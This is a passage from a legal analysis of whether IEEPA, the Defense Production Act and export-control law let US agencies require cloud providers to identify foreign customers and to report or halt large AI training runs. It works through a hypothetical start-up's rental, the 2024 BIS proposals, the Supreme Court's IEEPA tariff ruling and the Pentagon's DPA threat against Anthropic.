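Every US provider would have needed a written customer identification program. The provider would first have had to establish whether a customer and its beneficial owners were American. Beneficial owners were individuals who held at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. For foreigners, the provider would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to reach the account.

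The provider could then choose how to verify this information, using documents, other evidence or both, as long as its method gave it a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS decided against requiring national identification numbers after commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. The program would also have to specify when the provider would refuse an account, restrict it during checks or close it after failed checks.

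The proposal covered a wide range of services, including content delivery networks and the systems that translate website names into internet addresses. It also covered American resellers, but not the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, because BIS agreed with commenters that Executive Order 13984 concerned services offered by US persons. A foreign customer could therefore have rented from such a subsidiary without going through an identification program, unless the subsidiary was reselling the American company's services.

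Foreign resellers would need their own programs. An American provider would have to send a reseller's program to the department within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

#### Reports of training runs

A provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's qualifying training run. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the measures protecting the trained model from theft. An American company would also have had to report if it invested in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits and had reason to believe the developer would use them to train a qualifying model.

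BIS left the computing threshold out of the rule, planning to publish the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. The agency could then have raised a threshold that had become too low without repeating the rulemaking, but providers commenting on the proposal could not tell how many runs they would have to report.

The proposal came close to requiring providers to build a monitoring system. They would have had to report only the runs they knew of, but BIS defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and allowed officials to infer it from willful avoidance of the facts. Providers would also have had to describe to the department each year the tools they used to detect qualifying runs. A provider with no such tools could perhaps have said so, but this might have invited an inspection, since BIS would have decided which companies to inspect.

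#### Special measures and exemptions

The proposal's special measures came closest to a stop order. The Secretary could prohibit or impose conditions on accounts for customers in a country where a significant number of people used American cloud services for hacking, or for a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Either measure required an investigation and consultation with other departments, including State, Defense and Justice, and would expire after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

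These measures were much too slow for the example duty, which gives a provider one hour to halt a workload. Under the proposal, no provider would have had to apply a special measure until 180 days after the Secretary's determination. Alder, the start-up in the earlier example, would have finished its three-month training run long before then.

A provider could be exempt from the identification requirements if it ran an approved program to deter abuse, which meant looking for warning signs in its accounts, responding to them and keeping the program up to date. BIS would also consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and joined an industry group that shared data about threats. An exempt provider would still have to report training runs. BIS thus offered active monitoring as an alternative to identity checks, but did not require it of every provider.

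#### Penalties and costs

Executive Order 13984 did not mention penalties, so BIS used those in IEEPA. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Willful violations could bring a $1 million fine and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Unlike CALEA's penalties, these would matter to a large provider. If Alder were foreign and paid one dollar an hour for each of its twenty thousand chips, a 90-day rental would cost $43.2 million. A penalty based on the whole rental could reach $86.4 million, compared with CALEA's maximum of $900,000 for 90 days of noncompliance.

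BIS estimated the total cost of compliance at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide mainly because the agency did not know how many companies it would regulate. It assumed about 25 providers for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one. The higher count included every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not resell cloud services.

The calculation also indicates that BIS saw the standing obligations it proposed as paperwork. It consists of the hours that operations managers and lawyers would spend reading the rule, designing programs, checking customers and filing reports. BIS allowed an average of 20 minutes to identify a customer and record the result, and another 20 to report a training run. BIS included no separate figure for building equipment or software to detect or stop training.

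### What remains of the proposal

BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated page that pairs proposed rules with final ones, shows none for this proposal. The page is undated, however, and is weak evidence on its own. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), published in August, covers rules the department is developing or reviewing, but an entry there would not bind anyone. On this evidence, providers had no duties under the customer-identification rule in December 2026.

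President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instructions behind the AI parts of the proposal. Executive Order 13984, which supports the older parts, remains in force.

| Part of the 2024 proposal | Executive order behind it | Position since the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers | 13984 | Still has a basis |
| Records of those checks | 13984 | Still has a basis |
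| Special measures | 13984 | Still has a basis |
| Identification programs at foreign resellers | 14110 | Has lost its express basis |
| Reports of foreign training runs | 14110 | Has lost its basis |

BIS could try to keep some of the reseller requirements by relying on Executive Order 13984, which calls for procedures to verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of a cloud service. A reseller's customer is arguably a sub-lessee. The requirement to report AI training is harder to defend. The proposal's formal list of authorities cited Executive Order 13984 and omitted 14110, but 13984 does not direct the department to collect such reports.

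The revocation did not change IEEPA. A president who wanted training reports could sign a new order relying on section 1702(a)(2) and the existing cyber emergency. BIS would then have a basis for proposing to require the reports again, subject to any limits courts place on the statute.

### The Supreme Court reads IEEPA

Those limits became clearer on February 20, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources*. President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. Small businesses and twelve states sued. The government relied on the President's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this power does not include tariffs.

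Roberts wrote for the majority, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Kagan, Neil Gorsuch, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson. He accepted that "regulate" covers much of what governments do. But a tariff is a tax, and the government could not identify any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress gives the President power over tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the rate or duration.

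The majority also looked at the verbs around "regulate". Each describes something a president might do to impose sanctions on foreigners or to control Americans who do business abroad, such as blocking an import or prohibiting a transaction, and none involves raising money. Roberts wrote that the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink" if "regulate" were as broad as the main dissent suggested.

The government argued that because IEEPA lets the President compel a transaction at one extreme and prohibit it at the other, it should also allow milder steps in between. This argument could also matter for cloud rules. The majority replied that tariffs do not lie between those extremes but differ "in kind, not degree" from the powers Congress listed.

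#### The split over major questions

The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine. The doctrine requires clear authorization when the government claims an extraordinary power based on uncertain statutory language. Courts consider the power's economic and political significance and whether the government has ever used the statute that way. The Court had already applied this reasoning to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate affecting 84 million people.

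Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett thought the doctrine defeated the tariffs, because no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years and the government said trillions of dollars were at stake. The three justices refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, or for tariffs because they affect foreign relations. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to reach the same result. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented and argued that IEEPA clearly authorized the tariffs.

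The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that only the sections of Roberts's opinion joined by all six justices in the majority are binding. Those sections include the holding on tariffs and the analysis of "regulate" and the verbs around it. The sections applying the major questions doctrine had only three votes, so lower courts do not have to follow them. Lower courts must still follow earlier majority decisions on the doctrine, including the student debt case, in which the Court declined to read an emergency statute more generously than other statutes.

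Even the three justices who applied the doctrine did not fully agree on what it requires. Barrett understood Gorsuch to require Congress to use precise language when it gives away any major power. She would accept less obvious clues in the statute and its context.

### What the ruling means for cloud rules

The ruling does not decide whether BIS can regulate cloud providers. The majority expressly declined to define the full extent of the President's power to regulate imports, and the case did not involve records, identity checks or computing services. Supporters and opponents of BIS's authority can still cite parts of its reasoning.

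The government has the better case on identity checks. Requiring a provider to know who a foreign customer is before doing business with them looks much like ordinary sanctions compliance. The requirement controls a transaction with a foreigner and raises no revenue. It also fits the majority's description of IEEPA as a statute for controlling domestic companies engaged in foreign commerce. Kagan wrote in her concurrence that measures such as import quotas and quarantines fit comfortably within "regulate" because they constrain or alter foreign transactions. An identity check also constrains or alters those transactions, on a smaller scale.

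Record-keeping requirements are even safer legally, because IEEPA separately authorizes the government to require records and reports, so the government does not have to read "regulate" broadly to cover them. The majority's main objection to tariffs was that Congress knew how to authorize them expressly and had not done so in IEEPA, and that objection does not apply to record keeping.

A challenger would probably also struggle to show that these requirements raise a major question. Even BIS's highest cost estimate was less than half of one percent of the nearly $50 billion at stake in the Court's earlier case on an eviction ban. It would help the challenger somewhat that the government had not previously run a customer-identification program for the whole cloud industry. But the techniques are familiar, and the statute expressly mentions records and reports.

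An order to build a monitoring or shutdown system is harder to defend. The government's best textual support is the phrase "direct and compel", which plainly allows the President to order action as well as forbid it. But the phrase applies to transfers or uses of property in which a foreigner has an interest. A shutdown system belongs to the provider, which would have to install it before any particular foreign customer arrived.

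A careful government lawyer would therefore use licensing rather than a direct order to build. Section 1702 lets the President act through "licenses", so BIS could allow only providers with an approved shutdown system to make large rentals to foreign customers. A company that did not want to build one could stop serving those customers. In form, the rule would regulate foreign transactions and would not order anyone to build anything.

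A challenger would reply that a power to prohibit something does not include every lesser condition, because the majority rejected a version of that argument for tariffs. This reply has some force but is not decisive, because a tariff raises revenue, which none of the listed powers does. A shutdown condition would help the President prevent or prohibit a foreign transaction, which the statute expressly permits. The government's position is stronger the closer the condition stays to that task, so a system limited to foreign customers' workloads would be easier to defend than one that a provider had to install across all its data centers.

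Two other points in the binding part of the opinion favor the challenger. The majority contrasted IEEPA with a trade statute that allows the President to take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and said IEEPA lacks such broad language. Section 1702(a)(2) does include the words "otherwise necessary," but they expand the power to demand information, not the power to order construction. The majority also treated the absence of any earlier IEEPA tariffs as strong evidence that the statute did not authorize them. No president appears to have used IEEPA to make an industry build shutdown systems, and BIS did not propose doing so in 2024.

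### The example duty when the customer is foreign

Suppose Alder is a German company renting its twenty thousand chips from an American provider. The cyber emergency is in force, the provider is under US jurisdiction, and Alder has an interest in the rental. BIS can meet the first three conditions if it can explain how the duty responds to foreign hacking.

The duty to identify customers is the easiest part to support because Executive Order 13984 specifically calls for it. The example duty would be narrower than BIS's proposal in one respect, since it applies only to customers renting more than 1,000 advanced chips. But hackers often need only a few ordinary servers, so BIS would have to explain why an anti-hacking rule focuses on the largest customers. Its best answer is that large amounts of computing power can produce models that automate attacks.

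A recordkeeping duty also has a good basis in section 1702(a)(2). The dates of Alder's rental and the machines it used are facts about a transaction with a foreign customer. The number of operations has to be estimated, but a provider can do this from the number of chips, their speed and how heavily they were used. BIS would have more difficulty justifying a demand that the provider inspect Alder's code to find out what the chips were doing, because at some point a duty to keep a record of a transaction becomes a duty to investigate it.

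The example duty requires notice within seven days of the start of a run, while the run may still be going on. IEEPA's words "before, during, or after" expressly allow reports at that stage. BIS lacks a current presidential instruction to collect these reports, so a new executive order would be the prudent first step. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also need a connection to the emergency. BIS could not rely on the size of the run alone, but it could argue that models trained at that scale are generally capable enough to help with hacking.

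The last part of the duty combines two powers. IEEPA very probably lets the President order a provider to stop a specified foreign workload, since the statute includes the words "prevent" and "prohibit". In 2001 Congress added the power to block dealings during an investigation, so officials would not always have to finish their inquiry before acting. An order aimed at Alder's use of the chips has a better chance than one aimed at the content of the model, which could fall under the exception for informational materials.

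The legal case is weakest for requiring providers to have a one-hour shutdown system ready in advance. The government could punish a provider that took three days to obey a valid order, which gives providers an incentive to prepare but doesn't require them to build the system. To require it, BIS would need to persuade a court that the license condition was a legitimate way to regulate foreign rentals.

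### The example duty when the customer is American

Now suppose Alder is an American start-up. Its founders, investors and lenders are all American, it uses its own data, and it rents chips in Virginia from an American provider. No foreign country or national has an interest in the rental or in anything Alder is using. Section 1702(a)(1)(B) therefore does not apply, because all nine of its verbs are limited to property in which there is a foreign interest.

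BIS could still require the provider to ask Alder a few questions. A provider must find out which customers are foreign before it can check them, and section 1702(a)(2) allows records that are "otherwise necessary to enforce" the main powers. That justification would end once the provider had established that Alder and its owners were American, and the 2024 proposal's requirements also ended there. IEEPA would not support a continuing log of Alder's workloads, a report of its training run or an order to shut it down.

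The government might also look for a foreign interest among Alder's shareholders and lenders, since "any interest" is broad language and many start-ups have a foreign shareholder. A foreign investor who owned 5 percent of Alder would not ordinarily own its data or its right to use the chips. But a foreign lender with a claim on Alder's property might have an interest in that property, and BIS could make a plausible case for regulating a transaction that involved it.

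It would be much harder to use such foreign connections to regulate the whole domestic industry. Almost every large company has a foreign investor, supplier or creditor. If any one of these brought all of a company's computing under IEEPA, the requirement of a foreign interest would exclude very little. A court would have to reconcile that reading with the majority's statement that IEEPA concerns foreign actors and domestic ones engaged in foreign commerce. The major questions doctrine would also matter most here, because the power to monitor and halt American companies' largest training runs would have enormous economic and political significance, even if the necessary systems were cheap.

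Declaring American AI development itself the emergency would not solve BIS's problem either, because IEEPA requires a threat that comes in whole or substantial part from abroad. If a president found that foreign spies were trying to steal an American company's models, that would be a foreign threat, and IEEPA would support action against the spies and the transactions they were involved in. It would not give BIS authority over a training run in which the spies had no interest.

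## The Defense Production Act and reporting of large training runs

IEEPA gives BIS very little authority when Alder, its investors and its cloud provider are all American. The DPA concerns American industry, so the government can use it without a foreign customer or an export. Congress passed it in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to demand reports from American AI developers. It is still the best existing basis for such reports, but in early December 2026 it was a week from expiring.

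### Three kinds of power

The DPA originally had seven titles, of which I, III and VII remain. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the other four lapse in 1953, including one that let the government requisition property. The President therefore cannot use the DPA to take over a data center.

Under the "priorities" power in Title I, the President can require a company to perform contracts that the government has rated as important before it performs any others. The President can also require a capable company to accept such a contract. The broader "allocations" power lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities as "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". BIS administers the main regulations for both powers.

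Title III lets the government support companies through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. CBS News reported that the Trump administration recently used it for fuel refining. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could attach oversight conditions to Title III contracts. A cloud provider might accept a subsidy to build a monitoring system on those terms, but it could also decline the money.

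Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers. The Biden administration used the one in section 705, which is the power to gather information. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements that the President approves, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over their actions under those agreements. Cloud providers could perhaps use such an agreement to compare records and catch a customer who splits a large training run among several of them, but section 708 cannot force a provider to join.

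### What section 705 allows

Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". It also lets the President "require such reports and the keeping of such records", inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The President has delegated this authority to the Commerce Department through Executive Order 13603.

The power covers only information that the President considers necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the DPA. Congress added that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. Companies can ask the government to keep their answers confidential. A person who willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000,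 up to a year in prison, or both.

BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of defense-related industries. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was limiting 3D printing in defense production, according to a government release carried by Newsroom America. BIS last assessed the American AI industry this way in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

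### What Executive Order 14110 required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers and from the owners of large computing clusters.

The developers were companies building "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to build them. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. Developers had to report on:

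- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the trained model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behavior.

Companies, individuals and organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a sufficiently large computing cluster had to report less. They had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

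A cloud provider with a large cluster would therefore have told the government where its machines were, but not that Alder was renting them. Alder would have had to report its own training run. The Biden administration asked providers to report on their customers only when those customers were foreign, and relied on IEEPA for that.

Because the definition of a dual-use model was hard to apply, the order required the Commerce Department to set technical thresholds. Until it did, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data center, were linked by a fast network and could together theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

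### The thresholds in chips and days

An AI chip's advertised speed is a theoretical maximum that real training runs don't reach, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The calculation below assumes 40 percent utilization, meaning that a run achieves 40 percent of the maximum. It uses the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip when President Biden signed the order, which is about 10¹⁵ operations per second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

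For Alder's 20,000 chips, the time needed to reach the model threshold is:

- useful speed of one chip: 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second
- useful speed of 20,000 chips: 4 × 10¹⁴ × 20,000 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second
- time to reach the threshold: 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

Alder rents its chips for only 90 days. With H100s, it would perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to require a report. With Nvidia's newer B200, which is about 2.25 times as fast, it would cross the threshold after 64 days.

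The cluster threshold uses theoretical speed, so utilization does not matter.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical speed (operations per second) | 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ |
| Days for 20,000 chips to perform 10²⁶ operations | 145 | 64 |
| Operations by 20,000 chips in 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips needed for a cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 | about 44,000 |

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40 percent utilization, would take 29 days to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. Alder's 20,000 chips fall well short of the threshold, even if they are B200s. If the provider had no other chips at that site, the order would not have required the provider to report anything, although Alder could have used the chips to train a reportable model.

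These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. H100s run roughly twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, so about 50,000 of them would meet the cluster threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as chips improve, which is one reason the order required the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions up to date.

### What became of the reports

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. By January 29, 2024, the department had announced on social media that it was doing so. The Institute for Law & AI found that the department had published neither a rule nor any details of what companies had to submit. Outsiders therefore had little way to judge how the department was using section 705.

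In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Companies would notify BIS every quarter if they had passed either threshold or expected to within six months. BIS would then send them questions about training, security and testing, which they would have 30 days to answer. The rule would add the requirement to BIS's existing regulations for industry surveys. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. It argued that the government needed to know whether American companies could supply safe and reliable AI for defense.

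The proposal was much narrower than the customer-identification rule. It would have required a handful of companies to report on their own activities. A cloud provider would have had to report its largest clusters, but not check its customers' identities or monitor what they ran.

BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the order. BIS appears never to have completed the rule, so it has never bound anyone. The revocation ended the President's instruction to collect the reports but did not change section 705. A later president could give the instruction again if Congress had kept the DPA in force.

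### Does "national defense" cover commercial AI?

No one challenged the reporting requirement in court before the revocation, so the main legal questions remain open. One is whether training a commercial AI model is closely enough related to national defense for the Act to apply.

Congress has repeatedly expanded the DPA's definition of national defense, which includes military production, homeland security, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, and directly related activities. The Institute for Law & AI points to government guidance under which officials can use the Title I powers against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. A model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon poses threats of this kind.

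*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes this breadth, arguing that an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" has turned a wartime law into a general economic tool. That is a strong argument for Congress to narrow the statute, but it is less useful in court because Congress wrote most of the expansion into the definition itself.

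Dean Ball of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas raised a narrower objection. In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a system for reviewing advanced AI models before release. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the DPA was an unlikely legal basis for this system. They doubted that the President could connect mandatory vetting of a model to a specific defense effort or to the state of American industry. They proposed voluntary testing instead.

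Their objection is more persuasive for a start-up's general-purpose chatbot than for the industry as a whole. A single model may have no military customer, but the military buys AI from several leading developers. The government can reasonably want to know how many American companies can train such models, where the necessary machines are, and whether foreign spies could steal them. These questions concern industrial capacity, which section 705 expressly covers. The connection is weaker if officials want the reports mainly to decide whether a model is safe enough for the public.

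Opponents of the Biden order also argued that the DPA is about increasing production and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considers both arguments legally dubious. Requiring a report does not restrict production, and section 705 does not require an emergency. A bill now before the House would add an emergency requirement to Title I, which supports the view that the current law has none.

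### Can the government keep asking indefinitely?

The text of section 705 favors the government here. It allows the President to require "reports", in the plural, and to do so by regulation, which normally creates a continuing obligation. It sets no limit on how often a company must report. A recordkeeping requirement also has to apply over time, since a company cannot keep records of events it failed to log.

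The history is less helpful to the government, because BIS's earlier surveys were one-time exercises. The Institute for Law & AI quotes President George H. W. Bush, who said when Congress renewed the DPA in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". His remark does not bind a court. But in *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court counted it against the government that decades had passed without a single IEEPA tariff, and a challenger could make a similar argument about the decades without standing reports under section 705.

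Ball and Frazier also argue from the structure of the DPA. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the act, and they see information gathering as a way to find weak points in supply chains. On this view, the government cannot make a supporting provision the center of a system for regulating AI.

That argument was about requiring companies to hand over models for vetting, and it is strong against such a requirement. It is weaker against quarterly reports about training runs, because Congress expressly authorized reports. The purpose requirement still matters. BIS would have a strong case if it collected reports for three years to study the industry's capacity and published what it was trying to learn. If it collected them indefinitely and used them only to supervise individual developers, a court could reasonably question whether they helped administer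 any part of the DPA.

A challenger might also invoke the major questions doctrine, but that argument is weak against a requirement that about 15 companies file reports. It would be stronger against a rule that let the government use the reports to decide who could train a model.

### Obtaining information and creating it

Unlike a one-time survey, the example duty may require a provider to create logs and install systems to produce them.

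Section 705 covers some of this. The power to require "the keeping of such records" would mean little if a company could avoid it by keeping no records, so BIS could require a provider to log which machines a customer used and for how long. It could probably also require a reasonable estimate of the number of operations, which the provider can calculate as in the example above. If the provider needed new software to keep the log, that expense would be part of the cost of keeping the record.

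This is harder to extend to information that someone would have to investigate or experiment to produce, such as red-team results. Ball and Frazier describe the Biden order as requiring companies to test their models, while the Institute for Law & AI describes it as requiring them to report test results. The difference would matter to a developer that had run no tests. It could truthfully answer that it had no results, and section 705 does not clearly authorize the government to make it run any. Similarly, a provider could report the name Alder gave when it opened its account, but checking that name against passports and company registers would mean investigating on the government's behalf.

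No reasonable reading of the Act's information-gathering authority covers a requirement to build a shutdown system. Such a system produces no information, and the power to inspect a data center does not include the power to alter its equipment. The government would need to look to Title I for authority to require one.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The government came close to testing Title I on an AI company in February 2026. Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted all such contracts to permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not agree by that Friday.

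In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, published the next day, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) inferred that Hegseth meant Title I and called this an enormous escalation from the reports Biden had required. Whether it would work depended on what the government asked for.

If the Pentagon only wanted to use Claude before other customers, the priorities power would clearly cover it. Whether the Act also allowed the Pentagon to remove the contractual restrictions was less clear. The government could argue that it was buying the same model on different terms, and that it could allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President thought necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its product and that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocations power arguably favored the government,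 though neither side was certain to win.

The Pentagon might also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model. That would look much more like ordering a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has argued that if Congress meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily sell, it should have said so clearly in the DPA. Some agencies take the opposite view. The regulations partly support Baker. By default, a company can reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

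The government's one argument for the broader reading was that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, and retraining a model could count as development. Rozenshtein nevertheless compared the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. The DPA expressly authorizes the government to compel companies, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position.

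The deadline passed without a DPA order. On February 27, President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but that dispute concerned the government's powers as a buyer and did not settle what Title I allows.

The episode therefore sets no legal precedent, but the arguments also apply to cloud providers. Providers already sell computing capacity, so the government could very probably use Title I to get priority access to it. A provider that had never built or sold a one-hour shutdown system could object to building one on the same grounds that Anthropic would have objected to retraining. It could also argue that the order has less in common with a defense contract than the Pentagon's demand did, because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude itself, whereas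 a regulator would be ordering the provider to build a system for controlling other customers.

### A sunset that keeps moving

Most of the DPA has always been temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress usually acts in time, but the main powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

Since then, Congress has renewed the act for months at a time. In December 2025, the annual defense bill moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A stopgap spending law then extended the act again. A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) proposed a new date of December 11, 2026, and the final text made that change to the sunset clause in the U.S. Code. President Trump signed the law on September 2, according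 to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The extension changed only the expiry date.

Government funding runs out on the same day. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that Congress had not yet passed another stopgap funding law, and that lawmakers expected one lasting until February or March. Such a law would extend the DPA only if Congress included a separate provision for it, as it did in September. Congress does not appear to have renewed the DPA again by December 5.

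Members of Congress have proposed longer extensions. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes H.R. 7688, which would renew the act until September 30, 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August. Representative Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* would use the next annual defense bill to extend the act to 2031.

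H.R. 7688 would also limit the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, which would make it harder to use Title I against an AI company at other times. The bill's main changes to information gathering concern what federal agencies must report about their own use of the DPA, so it would not resolve the dispute over section 705.

If the act lapses, its sunset clause ends Title VII except for a few listed sections, including section 708 on voluntary agreements. Section 705 is not listed, so a company would have good reason to challenge a demand for reports made during a lapse. The government could argue that it can still demand them because section 705 refers to a period of two years after the act ends.

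### The example duty under the DPA

Suppose again that Alder is entirely American and rents 20,000 B200 chips for 90 days, and that BIS now relies on the DPA. Alder's run will take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the example duty's reporting threshold.

| Part of the duty | Best basis | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Section 705 | Moderate for collecting names and ownership details; weak for verifying them |
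| Record | Section 705 | Strong if the records serve a defined study |
| Report | Section 705 | Strong for a limited period; less certain if permanent |
| Stop | Title I | Weak for an individual order; very weak for a standing shutdown system |

BIS could avoid part of the identification problem by asking Alder directly. Section 705 applies to "any person", so BIS can require a developer to name its owners and report its own training. This requirement would also cover developers that train on their own machines, which the example duty does not. BIS could still use providers' reports to check what developers disclosed, for example by comparing Alder's account of its run with the provider's log.

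The provider must keep its log until two years after Alder closes its account, but Congress has recently been renewing section 705 for less than a year at a time. The provider would therefore have to keep records for longer than the government could be sure of having the authority to demand them.

An order to stop Alder's run would have to rely on Title I. In theory, the government could allocate AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order other companies to put different work first. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this is unlikely and calls it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act. It also says the allocations power has not been used since the Cold War, although Rozenshtein counts pandemic orders that redirected medical supplies to domestic use as an example. Even those orders moved scarce goods to people who needed them, rather than stopping an activity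 because the government considered it dangerous.

The government could use the priorities power indirectly. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for the 20,000 chips Alder was using, the provider might have to interrupt Alder's work to fill it. But the government would need a genuine defense use for the chips and would have to pay for them. It could not expect the provider to respond within an hour, and Alder could resume the run with another company. The purchase also would not require the provider to build anything.

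BIS is well placed to administer the parts of the duty that section 705 supports, because it already designs compulsory surveys, handles confidential business data and follows up with companies that do not answer. As under CALEA, however, the penalty of a $10,000 fine would mean little to a large provider, so the threat of prosecution would matter far more.

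## Export control law and remote access to AI chips

ECRA has no sunset, unlike the DPA, and does not require a declared emergency, unlike IEEPA. BIS relied on it for the interim final rule of November 19, 2026, which restricts the supply of AI chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. ECRA is harder to apply to remote access because it mainly controls exports, and a customer who rents a chip over a network never receives it.

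### What ECRA controls

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* requires the President to control "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" subject to US jurisdiction, including goods, software and technology. An export takes an item out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's end use or end user within a foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. BIS applies these powers through the Export Administration Regulations, which require a license for some combinations of item, destination, user and purpose.

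A chip can remain subject to US jurisdiction wherever it goes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia may need a US license even if it has never been in the United States.

ECRA also covers activities of US persons, wherever they are, but only in connection with a short list of subjects that, according to the U.S. Code, includes missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. This power matters for cloud computing because renting out a chip is an activity even if it is not an export. If Alder were a front for a foreign intelligence service, BIS could require an American provider to get a license before serving it, even from a data center in Virginia. To require a license for serving an ordinary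 commercial customer, BIS has to find an export, a reexport or a transfer.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

In 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that they did not apply to the service of providing computational capacity, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS took the same view of software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

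According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license. A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them at a data center in a neighboring country.
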